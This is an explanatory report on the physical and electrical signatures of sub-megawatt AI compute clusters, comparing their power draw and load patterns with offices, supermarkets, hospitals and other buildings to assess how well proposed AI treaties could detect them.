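# Physical signatures of sub-megawatt AI clusters and why they blend into ordinary buildings

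## What a small AI cluster is and why anyone would look for one

An AI cluster is a group of computers that work together over a fast local network to train or run artificial intelligence models. Clusters range in size from part of one equipment rack, drawing about twenty kilowatts, to purpose-built campuses. A sub-megawatt cluster draws less than 1,000 kilowatts in total, including cooling, as do many shops, offices and hospitals. This overlap matters for agreements on AI because several proposals depend on finding every cluster above a set size, and the sizes they propose are small.

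### Hardware and units

Most of the computing in a cluster is done by accelerators, chips that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The accelerators sit inside servers, each a single computer in a metal case with ordinary processors, power supplies and fans. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on computing as an instrument of national power, uses Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 GPUs, as its baseline, though it says the H100 is nearing the end of its life. Operators stack servers in racks, steel frames about two metres tall, and connect them with cables that carry data far faster than a normal internet line.

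Chips differ in speed, so people who write about AI agreements count them in H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16. A TFLOP/s is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and FP16 is a format that stores each number in 16 bits. A newer, faster chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent, so a building can hold many more H100-equivalents than chips.

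A kilowatt measures how fast a site uses electricity, and a kilowatt-hour measures how much it has used over time. A cluster that draws a steady 100 kilowatts uses 2,400 kilowatt-hours in a day. An office that drew 300 kilowatts for eight working hours and nothing the rest of the day would use the same amount, but an hourly graph would show a flat line for the cluster and a tall block for the office.

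### Why proposed agreements reach down to a few servers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of runs from 10^22. Outsiders cannot easily count the operations in a training run, so the draft allows large concentrations of AI chips only in monitored facilities.

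A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 TFLOP/s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job over a network. Two eight-GPU H100 servers have exactly 16 H100s, so they fall outside the definition. Three in one building meet it, and Scher and colleagues list this case as an example. They estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

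The choice of 16 follows largely from how long a prohibited training run would take. A version of the treaty appears on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, with notes that set out the calculation. They assume that the chips run in FP8, an 8-bit format in which an H100 is about twice as fast as in FP16, and that they reach half their theoretical speed. Then:

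16 chips × 1,980 TFLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, a run on 16 H100s reaches the monitored range (10^22 operations) in 7.3 days and the prohibited range (10^24) in two years. The same notes give two reasons for setting the limit at 16: very few private individuals own that many H100s, and clusters get harder to find as the permitted size shrinks. According to the notes, the limit might have to drop to 8. People disagree about whether even a limit of 16 could be enforced.

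Other proposals set higher thresholds, though still far below the size of a commercial AI data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Besides the MIRI draft, two of those four set limits on processing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence starting at 10^17 operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one starting at 10^18. At 990 TFLOP/s per H100, these limits equal roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

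These numbers may also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year, and they infer that the cluster size worth monitoring shrinks at the same pace. If that held for four years, a limit of 1,000 H100s would have to fall to about 12 to give the same protection. This extrapolates from a historical average, and the draft treaty restricts AI research partly to break the trend.

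Registration would cover only the clusters whose owners declare them, so the rest would have to be found by searching. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking newly made chips is feasible because so few companies can make them, but that chips already in circulation are harder to track. They cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. They think much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but that could still leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't establish where the chip is.

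### What fits under the limit

Small clusters also matter because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the file and enough memory can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight". Running a copy of a closed model would take no more hardware than running an open model of the same size and design. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft concentrates on training. They write that if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by being run, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive measures.

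The treaty's definition now includes memory to address a weakness in enforcing limits on training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) explains that the original definition was hard to enforce against training spread over many sites that each stayed below the limit. The revised definition covers any cluster whose computing capacity or accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the memory limit is 1,280 GB. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of such distributed training and multiplies the number of sites by five. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

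The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to get bytes. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, therefore needs 1,000 GB, or one terabyte (TB), for its weights, which fits in 1,280 GB.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a current model of about that size. Its weights are available on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, which announced this on 29 October in *Welcome Le Chonk* (2026). According to a Polish technology report, Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses some 52 billion of them for any one piece of text. The rest must still be in memory because the model switches between groups of parameters as it runs. The official 8-bit version takes up a little over 1 TB.

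So the weights fit under the limit with 230 GB to spare, but running the model takes additional memory. A running model stores a record of the text it has processed so far (the KV cache), which grows with the length of that text, and the software needs its own buffers. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own machines, puts the total at 1.2 TB for 8 bits per parameter. That leaves perhaps 80 GB, which is tight for long documents or many simultaneous users. At 4 bits, the total drops to 630 GB, about half the limit.

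By the same arithmetic, other open-weight models fall on either side of the line. The parameter counts for the two Chinese models come from Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.675 trillion | 675 GB | 338 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |
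| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger than this estimate. Mistral's own 4-bit version of Large 4 takes about 610 GB, not 525. Still, the method works fairly well in practice. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB of accelerator memory, which is too little for Mistral Large 3 at 8 bits but plenty at 4. NVIDIA's documentation page for the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists the H100 for single-server use only with the 4-bit version, and lists the 8-bit version only for chips with more memory.

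Much smaller machines can also run these models, though slowly. Spider's Web reports that Hugging Face's team ran Large 4 at about 15 tokens (word fragments) per second on one Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. To fit in that memory, the weights must have been compressed further than in Mistral's 4-bit version. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral's own compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 GPUs. A limit of 16 H100s therefore cannot stop people from running trillion-parameter models. It can restrict how many copies run at one site and how fast they run, which matters if the concern is thousands of AI agents at work rather than one.

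### Three questions to ask of any sensor

Claims that some method "can detect" a data center often run together three separate questions.

- Can the sensor register the site at all? A thermal camera in orbit averages the temperature over a patch of ground, and if the patch is much larger than the roof, a small source of heat may disappear into the average. An electricity meter on the supply cable has no such trouble, even with two or three servers.
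- Does the reading separate the site from other buildings? The ordinary buildings that give the same reading are the cluster's reference class on that sensor. For a load of 100 kilowatts, Koopmanschap and Barten point to mid-size commercial electricity customers, who number in the millions.
- Does the reading show that the load is AI? A steady draw of 10 megawatts stands out in a utility's records. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw power in much the same way, and so, as Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, the size of the load does not identify a site as AI.

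A method can do well on one of these and fail on the next. The electricity meter, for example, registers almost everything but identifies very little of it. Separating clusters from ordinary buildings is also harder than it sounds when there are many ordinary buildings. Suppose a test flags every real cluster and wrongly flags only one ordinary building in a thousand. Among a million buildings, ten of them with clusters, it would produce about a thousand false alarms, so an inspector would visit roughly a hundred ordinary buildings for each real cluster.

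Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a measure stops being effective the "enforcement breaking point". For detection, this is the facility size below which a method can no longer distinguish clusters from ordinary buildings. Deliberate concealment would raise that size, since a disguised site must be larger to stand out.

### A ladder of sizes

Five cluster sizes cover the range in which the answers change. The training times in the table come from the same calculation as for 16 H100s, assuming the same 8-bit format and 50 percent efficiency. They are somewhat too short for the larger clusters, which lose more time to communication between chips.

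| H100s | Eight-GPU servers | Capacity in FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Accelerator memory | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 15,840 | 1.28 TB | 2 years |
| 100 | 13 | 99,000 | 8 TB | 117 days |
| 500 | 63 | 495,000 | 40 TB | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 125 | 990,000 | 80 TB | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 9,900,000 | 800 TB | 28 hours |

Sixteen H100s is the MIRI limit, and 100 and 1,000 are close to the licensing thresholds of Miotti and Aguirre. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about a megawatt, which is the upper edge of the sub-megawatt range, and 500 is well within it. Larger sizes are included for comparison. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that detection gets much harder below that. The notes on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe a similar decline in detectability, from "likely also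 relatively easy" at 10,000 chips to "unclear" at 1,000 and possibly "quite difficult" below 100.

The ladder measures computing capacity, which is only loosely related to electricity use. Newer accelerators do more calculations per watt than the H100, so a site that uses them can reach the same capacity with less power.

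## How much electricity a small cluster draws, and in what pattern

A cluster's electricity use depends on how many servers it has, how hard they work and how much power the building needs to keep them cool. The usual estimate multiplies these together:

facility power = number of servers × server power × utilization × PUE

Server power is the nameplate figure, the maximum draw the manufacturer states. Utilization is the share of that maximum the servers actually draw. It differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software reports, which measures how busy the chips are. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.3, when a site feeds 100 kW to its servers, another 30 kW goes to cooling, pumps and losses in its electrical equipment.

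### The nameplate budget

NVIDIA gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for the eight-chip DGX H100. The chips account for a little over half of that, at up to 700 watts each, or 5.6 kW for eight, according to NVIDIA's H100 datasheet. The *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, an NVIDIA carbon-footprint document, lists the same 5.6 kW as typical consumption for the board that carries them. The rest of the server's power goes to ordinary processors, memory, storage, network cards and fans.

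Other numbers in the server's specifications are easy to misread. Its six 3.3 kW power supplies add up to 19.8 kW, but two are spares. The listed heat output of 38,557 BTU per hour converts to 11.3 kW, which is more than the stated electrical maximum, although a server cannot keep giving off more energy as heat than it takes in as electricity. The studies below all use 10.2 kW.

Two servers at full nameplate power and a PUE of 1.3 come to:

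2 × 10.2 kW × 1 × 1.3 ≈ 27 kW

That is the budget for 16 H100s. Thirteen servers (104 chips) need 172 kW, and 64 servers (512 chips) need 849 kW. One megawatt is enough for 75 servers, or 600 chips. The servers take up little floor space. A rack typically holds four, according to NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* for large DGX installations, so 600 chips fit in 19 racks.

The PUE of 1.3 is an assumption. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) uses the same value to simulate a site of about this size. Alphabet reported 1.1 for its own data centers in 2023, and *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) adopts that figure for a large training cluster. A few racks in a converted storeroom could easily have a PUE above 1.3. The choice matters near the top of the range, where the 64-server cluster needs 718 kW at a PUE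 of 1.1 but more than a megawatt (1,044 kW) at 1.6.

PUE also counts some cooling as computing. The DGX H100 has twelve fan modules inside the case, and Newkirk and colleagues point out that a meter on the server includes the fans' electricity in the computing total. PUE changes with the weather too, which a single yearly figure cannot show.

### What servers draw in practice

Nameplate power is a design limit for wiring and circuit breakers, and servers rarely get near it. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power draw of one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, measured at the power strips in the rack. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle. Training a small image classifier used 4.68 kW when the chips were busy 36 percent of the time, and 6.26 kW when larger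 batches of images kept them busy 77 percent of the time. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on Llama2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, drew a median of 7.92 kW over eight hours. Even a stress test that loaded the GPUs, processors and memory together peaked at 8.48 kW, 17 percent below nameplate.

A single server might not represent a cluster, where machines also spend time waiting for each other. Newkirk and colleagues therefore combined the Brookhaven data with benchmark submissions from a cloud provider, Sustainable Metal Cloud, for groups of up to 64 servers. Average power draw did not exceed 76 percent of nameplate in any of their nine workloads, six of which are shown in the table.

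| Workload | Servers | Average per server | Highest reading | Average ÷ nameplate | Average ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 64 | 7.67 kW | 8.45 kW | 75% | 0.91 |
| Llama 70B | 8 | 7.73 kW | 8.73 kW | 76% | 0.89 |
| Llama 70B | 64 | 5.91 kW | 8.76 kW | 58% | 0.67 |
| Llama 13B | 1 | 7.79 kW | 8.42 kW | 76% | 0.93 |
| Image classifier, large batches | 1 | 5.76 kW | 6.48 kW | 56% | 0.89 |
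| Image classifier, small batches | 1 | 4.60 kW | 5.02 kW | 45% | 0.92 |

The average for Llama 70B on 64 servers was probably low because the run lasted about two minutes, and starting up and finishing took up much of that time.

The next table uses these measurements to estimate several power budgets. It assumes that each server draws 1.86 kW at idle and 7.79 kW in training (the highest average that Newkirk and colleagues found), with a PUE of 1.3 throughout.

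| H100s | Servers | Idle | Training | Nameplate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 5 kW | 20 kW | 27 kW |
| 104 | 13 | 31 kW | 132 kW | 172 kW |
| 512 | 64 | 155 kW | 648 kW | 849 kW |
| 1,000 | 125 | 302 kW | 1,266 kW | 1,658 kW |

By this measure, a megawatt can power about 780 H100s during training, compared with 600 based on nameplate power. The real number is probably somewhat lower because the formula leaves out storage and network switches in separate racks.

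Koopmanschap and Barten use a simpler rule of about 1 kW per H100, so 100 chips draw 100 kW and 10,000 draw 10 MW. But the DGX H100 datasheet they cite lists 10.2 kW for an eight-chip server, which is 1.275 kW per chip, or 1.66 kW with cooling at a PUE of 1.3. Measured draw is closer to the 1 kW rule, at 0.97 kW per chip for the server alone and 1.27 kW with cooling. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s training for 90 days in a very efficient building would use 49 gigawatt-hours, an average of 1.13 kW per chip for the whole site.

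So 1 kW per chip is a fair estimate of the server's draw but a low one for the whole site. The difference hardly matters for telling a 1 MW facility from a 10 MW one, but it matters for a cluster of 1,000 H100s. The rule puts that cluster at 1 MW, the edge of the sub-megawatt range, but at a PUE of 1.3 the site would draw 1.3 MW.

### Fewer kilowatts for the same computing

The agreements described above set their limits in H100-equivalents or operations per second, while a meter or a thermal camera responds to power. The power needed for a given computing speed depends on the chip. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of power recordings, lists the speed and power limit of four Nvidia data center chips. The table adds the plug-in card version of the H100, from Nvidia's datasheet.

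| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Maximum power | Watts per H100-equivalent | Chip power for 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 400 W | 1,270 | 20.3 kW |
| L40S | 362 | 350 W | 960 | 15.3 kW |
| H100 | 989 | 700 W | 700 | 11.2 kW |
| H100 plug-in card | 757 | 350 W | 460 | 7.3 kW |
| H200 | 989 | 700 W | 700 | 11.2 kW |

These figures cover only the chips, at their rated limits. The speeds in this table exclude sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia's datasheet includes it, so it lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOP/s. Comparing one chip's speed with sparsity to another's without it causes an error of a factor of two.

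The power needed for a given amount of computing fell by about 45 percent from the A100 to the H100. The plug-in card appears even more efficient, but the comparison overstates its efficiency because a chip with half the power budget will have more trouble sustaining its rated speed.

The H200 calculates no faster than the H100 and has the same power limit, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Only nine H200s fit within the MIRI treaty's memory limit of 1,280 GB, compared with 16 H100s. The power at the limit therefore drops from about 27 kW to about 15 kW at nameplate, with cooling, even though computing efficiency has not improved.

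Later hardware needs less power per H100-equivalent. Suppose an eight-chip server draws at most 14 kW and each chip runs 2.25 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly the step from the H100 to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. One such server counts as 18 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the MIRI limit of 16. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 56 servers and about 1,020 kW at a PUE of 1.3, compared with 1,658 kW for H100s. If one liquid-cooled rack holds 72 of the same chips and draws 120 kW, it counts as 162 H100-equivalents and needs 156 kW with cooling at the same PUE. Six of these racks would provide about 970 H100-equivalents for 936 kW.

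A limit fixed in H100-equivalents therefore covers clusters that draw less power with each chip generation. If the limit also has to fall as algorithms improve, the two effects multiply. A detection method that works only down to a fixed number of kilowatts then covers less and less of what the agreement prohibits.

### How the load changes over time

Utilities searching for hidden computing often look for flat loads, so the shape of the demand matters as well as its size. The standard measure of flatness is the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand over a period. A load that never changes has a load factor of 1.

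How steady a cluster's power draw appears depends on how often the instrument takes a reading. Many electricity meters record one value every 15 to 60 minutes, so swings that repeat every few seconds average out within each value. The draw can therefore look flat on a utility's meter even when an instrument that samples ten times a second shows large swings.

An idle cluster still draws power at a steady rate. At 1.86 kW per server, 64 idle servers and their cooling draw about 155 kW around the clock. The AI chips use little of that. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured 72.5 watts for each idle H100 at a US national laboratory, which would be 0.58 kW for eight. Memory, fans and other parts account for most of the remainder.

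### Training and fine-tuning

A long training run draws nearly constant power from hour to hour. The eight-hour Brookhaven run averaged 7.79 kW with a peak reading of 8.42 kW, a load factor (average divided by peak) of 0.93. In the GPT-3 benchmark on 64 servers, which lasted just under an hour, the average draw per server was 0.91 of the highest reading from any one server, so the cluster's total draw was probably steadier than this ratio implies.

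While a language model is training, its power draw fluctuates from second to second. Each chip repeatedly processes its share of the data, calculates how the model's parameters should change and exchanges results with the other chips. Power drops while the chips wait. Newkirk and colleagues describe the result as a square wave, with dips that occur on all servers at once when the machines synchronize. The image classifier in their data instead drew steady power from the end of start-up until the run finished.

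Wang and colleagues recorded the cycle in more detail by sampling power every tenth of a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, most of them on four GPUs. Each cycle contains short bursts of high power as the model processes a batch, followed by longer, more variable stretches as it works out the corrections. When the software saves a copy of the model, known as a checkpoint, calculation largely stops and power falls close to its level before the run began. These larger dips are evenly spaced if the operator saves at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues caution that the built-in sensors on some GPU models sample only part of the time, so very short spikes may look smaller than they were.

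*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a study of the risk that large clusters pose to power grids, cites swings in power draw that repeat every one to tens of seconds. It estimates a swing of 667 watts per H100 on the grid side, assuming that each chip moves between 700 and about 100 watts and that power supplies are 90 percent efficient. Its main example has 100,000 chips. Scaled down, the swing would be 11 kW for 16 chips, 69 kW for 104 and 341 kW for 512. These are upper limits, because they assume that every chip drops to idle at the same moment.

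Measured swings can still be a large part of the load. Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 16 servers with four H100s each, and their total draw moved between about 12 and 48 kW. The widest swings came when the software paused training to generate test images. But a 15-minute meter reading would record only the average of 90 ten-second swings. The whole run took 24 minutes, so a utility meter would have recorded two or three values.

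When runs are this short, their starts and stops interrupt the flat line more than the power swings within them do. Vercellino and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on 2 to 16 of the same servers. Power rose for about the first three minutes of each run while the servers loaded the model and prepared the data. The job took 86 minutes on 2 servers and 30 minutes on 16. If a cluster does one such job and then waits for the next, a 15-minute meter records a block of demand lasting about an hour, with idle power before and after.

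When enough work is waiting, jobs run back to back, the blocks merge, and the load factor stays close to that of a long training run. If a research group with 13 servers instead trains models for eight hours a day and leaves the machines on but idle for the other sixteen, the site draws 132 kW while training and 31 kW while idle, based on the figures in the budget table. It averages 65 kW, for a load factor of 0.49.

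### Running models for users

Inference, or running a finished model, alternates between two phases. The chips first read the user's text all at once. Wilkins and colleagues put power draw in this phase at 80 to 90 percent of the chips' maximum. The chips then write the answer one token at a time, drawing 40 to 60 percent because they spend much of that time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Between requests, their power draw falls back toward idle.

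A server with plenty of requests never drops that low. In the recordings by Wang and colleagues, more simultaneous requests raised the power until the chip reached its limit, and after that users waited longer. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the gap between low and high power widened from about 20 watts to about 1,100, and the fastest changes became about twenty times as steep. The timing of requests affected the shape of the load more than any other factor tested, including the chip, the size of the model and the length of the answers.

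Servers that answer separate users have no common cycle, unlike chips that train one model together. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) attributes this to the mix of short and long prompts, which puts each machine at a different stage of its work. In the paper's tests, a common software setting that splits long prompts into pieces made the power rise and fall more gently but left the peak almost unchanged.

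The power draw of servers for human users rises and falls together mainly because of the working day. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a site with 240 servers, each with eight A100 chips, running Llama 3.1 70B. They trained their simulator on measured power and ran it on one day of requests to a Microsoft coding service. The site's 16-bit computing speed equals that of about 600 H100s, so it is a useful model of a cluster near the top of the sub-megawatt range. Its nameplate power was 1.19 MW including cooling, but its demand peaked at 0.75 MW and averaged 0.63 MW, a load factor of 0.84. Demand rose in the afternoon and fell overnight, and the largest change between 15-minute readings was 0.11 MW.

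This pattern is less flat than that of a long training run but much flatter than that of the research group that goes home at five. It also covers only one simulated day of one kind of traffic. A service for a single company might get almost no requests at night, while one with users on several continents might have no quiet hours.

An operator with a backlog of inference work, such as documents to translate or code to check, can keep its chips busy day and night. Vercellino and colleagues expect such batch work to run close to the chips' maximum power and to vary less than a service that answers live requests. A utility would find it hard to distinguish from training using meter readings.

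A cluster's size also affects how much its load fluctuates. In the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, the standard deviation of demand was 58 percent of the average for a single server and 13 percent for the whole site of 240 servers. If the servers had been independent, the site's figure would have been about 4 percent. The difference probably comes from the daily rhythm that all the servers follow. With only two servers, very little of the variation averages out, so the load fluctuates sharply from second to second. A 15-minute meter hides much of this when requests are frequent, but when they are infrequent, its readings rise and fall with individual users' activity.

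## How the load compares with offices, shops, crypto mines and small data centers

A cluster that draws a constant 100 kW, enough for about 80 H100s in training, uses 876,000 kWh a year (100 kW × 8,760 hours). It stands out only if few ordinary buildings use that much electricity, or if few use it as steadily.

The most detailed public figures come from the United States. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs the Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS), which covers shops, offices, hospitals, schools, warehouses and similar buildings but not factories. EIA's survey page still featured the 2018 edition in 2026, so the numbers are old. They also come from a sample, and the figures for smaller categories are rough. The count of hospitals, for example, has a standard error of 19 percent. The tables used here give annual totals but not peak demand or hourly readings,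 so any load factor for these buildings is an estimate.

### What 876,000 kilowatt-hours looks like as a building

The average commercial building used 213,000 kWh in 2018, according to EIA's *Table C14. Electricity consumption and expenditure intensities, 2018* (2022). That is an average draw of 24 kW, slightly more than two H100 servers and their cooling draw during training. A 100 kW cluster uses as much electricity as four average buildings.

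Offices used 13.6 kWh per square foot, according to EIA's *Table E6. Electricity consumption intensities (in kilowatthours [kWh]) by end use, 2018* (2022). The office that matches the cluster therefore has a floor area of:

876,000 kWh ÷ 13.6 kWh per square foot ≈ 64,400 square feet

That is about 6,000 square metres. EIA counted 970,000 American offices, of which 35,000 had between 50,001 and 100,000 square feet and 28,000 were larger. So between 28,000 and 63,000 offices are big enough, or about 47,000 if the number of offices falls smoothly with size within the 50,001 to 100,000 bracket.

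The same division works for other buildings. The next table combines those intensities with building counts from EIA's *Table C13. Total electricity consumption and expenditures, 2018* (2022). The rows for nursing homes and strip shopping centers come from EIA's *Table C22. Electricity consumption totals and conditional intensities by building activity subcategories*.

| Building | Number in the US | kWh per square foot | Average load per building | Floor area that uses 876,000 kWh |
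|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 792,000 | 5.8 | 14 kW | 151,000 sq ft |
| Office | 970,000 | 13.6 | 27 kW | 64,400 sq ft |
| Nursing home | 38,000 | 19.4 | 90 kW | 45,200 sq ft |
| Strip shopping center | 166,000 | 20.6 | 70 kW | 42,500 sq ft |
| Building with large cold storage | 69,000 | 23.9 | 142 kW | 36,700 sq ft |
| Hospital | 9,000 | 28.8 | 870 kW | 30,400 sq ft |
| Food shop | 163,000 | 53.3 | 38 kW | 16,400 sq ft |

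The average convenience store uses 156,000 kWh a year and the average grocery store uses 1.0 million kWh, according to an ABC 17 News article on the survey's results. The grocery store figure works out to an average load of 114 kW, so an ordinary supermarket is one of the closest matches to a 100 kW cluster. Dividing the sector's total by the grocery store average gives about 34,000 such stores. The true number is higher because the survey counts a grocery store in a strip shopping center as part of the center, as EIA's *Food Sales* explains.

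Hospitals match the top of the sub-megawatt range. The average one draws 870 kW, which is more than 512 H100s draw in training.

Electricity use per square foot distinguishes a cluster from these buildings far better than total use does. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container, which has a floor of roughly 320 square feet. At a constant 100 kW, it would use about 2,700 kWh per square foot a year, or fifty times the figure for food shops. But calculating this requires a meter reading and a floor area for the same space, and a meter often covers a whole building. Spread over 10,000 square feet, the same 876,000 kWh a year is 88 kWh per square foot, which is still unusual, but the figure keeps falling as the metered area grows.

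### Hundreds of thousands of buildings, not millions

The survey can also be used to check Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that a 100 kW load sits among millions of mid-size commercial customers. In their appendix, they narrow the group to customers with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations, and still put it at millions in the United States. The CBECS table they cite covers 5.9 million buildings, but it sorts them by floor area, and 4.2 million have 10,000 square feet or less. At the average intensity of 12.6 kWh per square foot per year, a 10,000-square-foot building draws only 14 kW.

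EIA also sorts buildings by electricity use, which gives a more direct comparison. It counts 257,000 buildings that used between 500,001 and 1,000,000 kWh and 210,000 that used more, so between 210,000 and 467,000 buildings used at least 876,000 kWh. The next table gives the same range for other cluster sizes. Its last column assumes that the number of buildings falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes between the survey's brackets.

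| Constant load | Annual use | Buildings that use at least as much | Estimate within that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW | 175,000 kWh | 467,000 to 1.75 million | 1.1 million |
| 100 kW | 876,000 kWh | 210,000 to 467,000 | 245,000 |
| 500 kW | 4.38 million kWh | 22,000 to 210,000 | 27,000 |
| 1 MW | 8.76 million kWh | fewer than 22,000 | perhaps 10,000 |

The survey supports an estimate of hundreds of thousands of buildings at 100 kW. The estimate would be in the millions for a load of around 10 kW, which is less than two H100 servers draw in training. If an investigator looks only for buildings within 25 percent of 100 kW, the same method leaves about 155,000.

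The narrower version of the claim is also wrong. EIA counts 637,000 buildings of all sizes that are open continuously, and their average load is 64 kW. Even if all of them had a flat load of the right size, there would be fewer than a million such buildings.

Buildings and electricity customers don't match one to one, which could explain part of the gap. One building may have several tenants, each with a meter, and some customers have no commercial building. But splitting a building among several meters makes each load smaller, so it mostly moves customers out of the 100 kW range. Factories would add to the count, but the amount can't be estimated from CBECS.

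The correction makes little difference to an inspector who has only annual totals, since nobody can visit 245,000 buildings. It matters more when the inspector has other evidence. A second test that rules out 99 percent of ordinary buildings would leave about 2,500 to check, rather than the tens of thousands that would remain without the correction.

The estimated number of American buildings with the same annual electricity use as a cluster also falls quickly with the cluster's size, by a factor of about 25 between 100 kW and 1 MW. At 1 MW, they are mostly hospitals, large offices, shopping malls and other big sites, which a utility can list by name.

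### When buildings use their electricity

Opening hours give a first idea of how flat a building's load is. According to EIA, the average office is open 54 hours a week, food shops 110 hours and hospitals all 168. Suppose a building draws one steady level while open and a lower steady level while closed. Its load factor is then:

load factor = s + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of the week the building is open, and b is its closed-hours draw as a fraction of its open-hours draw. An office open 54 of the week's 168 hours has an s of 0.32. If it draws 30 percent as much power at night and on weekends as in working hours, its load factor is about 0.53. If it draws 50 percent as much, its load factor is 0.66.

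These values are probably too high for a full year, because the annual peak falls on an unusually hot or cold day and the formula ignores weather. Even so, the 64,400-square-foot office would have a different load pattern from a cluster with the same annual use. The office would draw about 190 kW in working hours and 57 kW the rest of the time, while the cluster would stay near 100 kW. On a graph of hourly readings, the office's week would appear as five tall blocks followed by a low weekend.

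Some clusters are less steady. The research group that trains models only eight hours a day has a load factor of 0.49, similar to an office's.

Supermarkets are harder to tell apart from a cluster because their refrigerators keep running after closing. Refrigeration takes 48 percent of the electricity that food shops use, or 25.5 of 53.3 kWh per square foot a year. If refrigeration were constant and everything else ran only during the 110 open hours a week, the load factor would be 0.78, and the average grocery store would draw about 145 kW by day and 55 kW at night. Some lights and fans stay on after closing, which would flatten the load, but hot weather would make it more variable because refrigeration has to work harder.

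A strip shopping center has a similar total but a different weekly pattern. Shopping malls of all kinds are open an average of 61 hours a week, close to an office, so with the same 30 percent overnight draw their load factor would be about 0.55. Some centers contain a supermarket, which would raise the load factor.

Hospitals and nursing homes never close, but their loads still vary. Clinics, kitchens and operating theatres are busier by day, and cooling follows the weather, so opening hours alone can't give a load factor. Ventilation accounts for 8.4 of the 28.8 kWh per square foot that a hospital uses, and much of it has to run at all hours. It seems safe to say only that night-time draw in these buildings remains a large part of daytime draw.

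Cold stores probably have a load more like a cluster's, since keeping a room frozen takes power around the clock. CBECS is a poor guide to them because its category covers any building with a large cold storage area, including buildings that mainly do something else. Refrigeration accounts for 6.2 of the 23.9 kWh per square foot these buildings use, or about a quarter. In a dedicated cold store, refrigeration would take a larger share, and the load would be flatter over the day and higher in summer.

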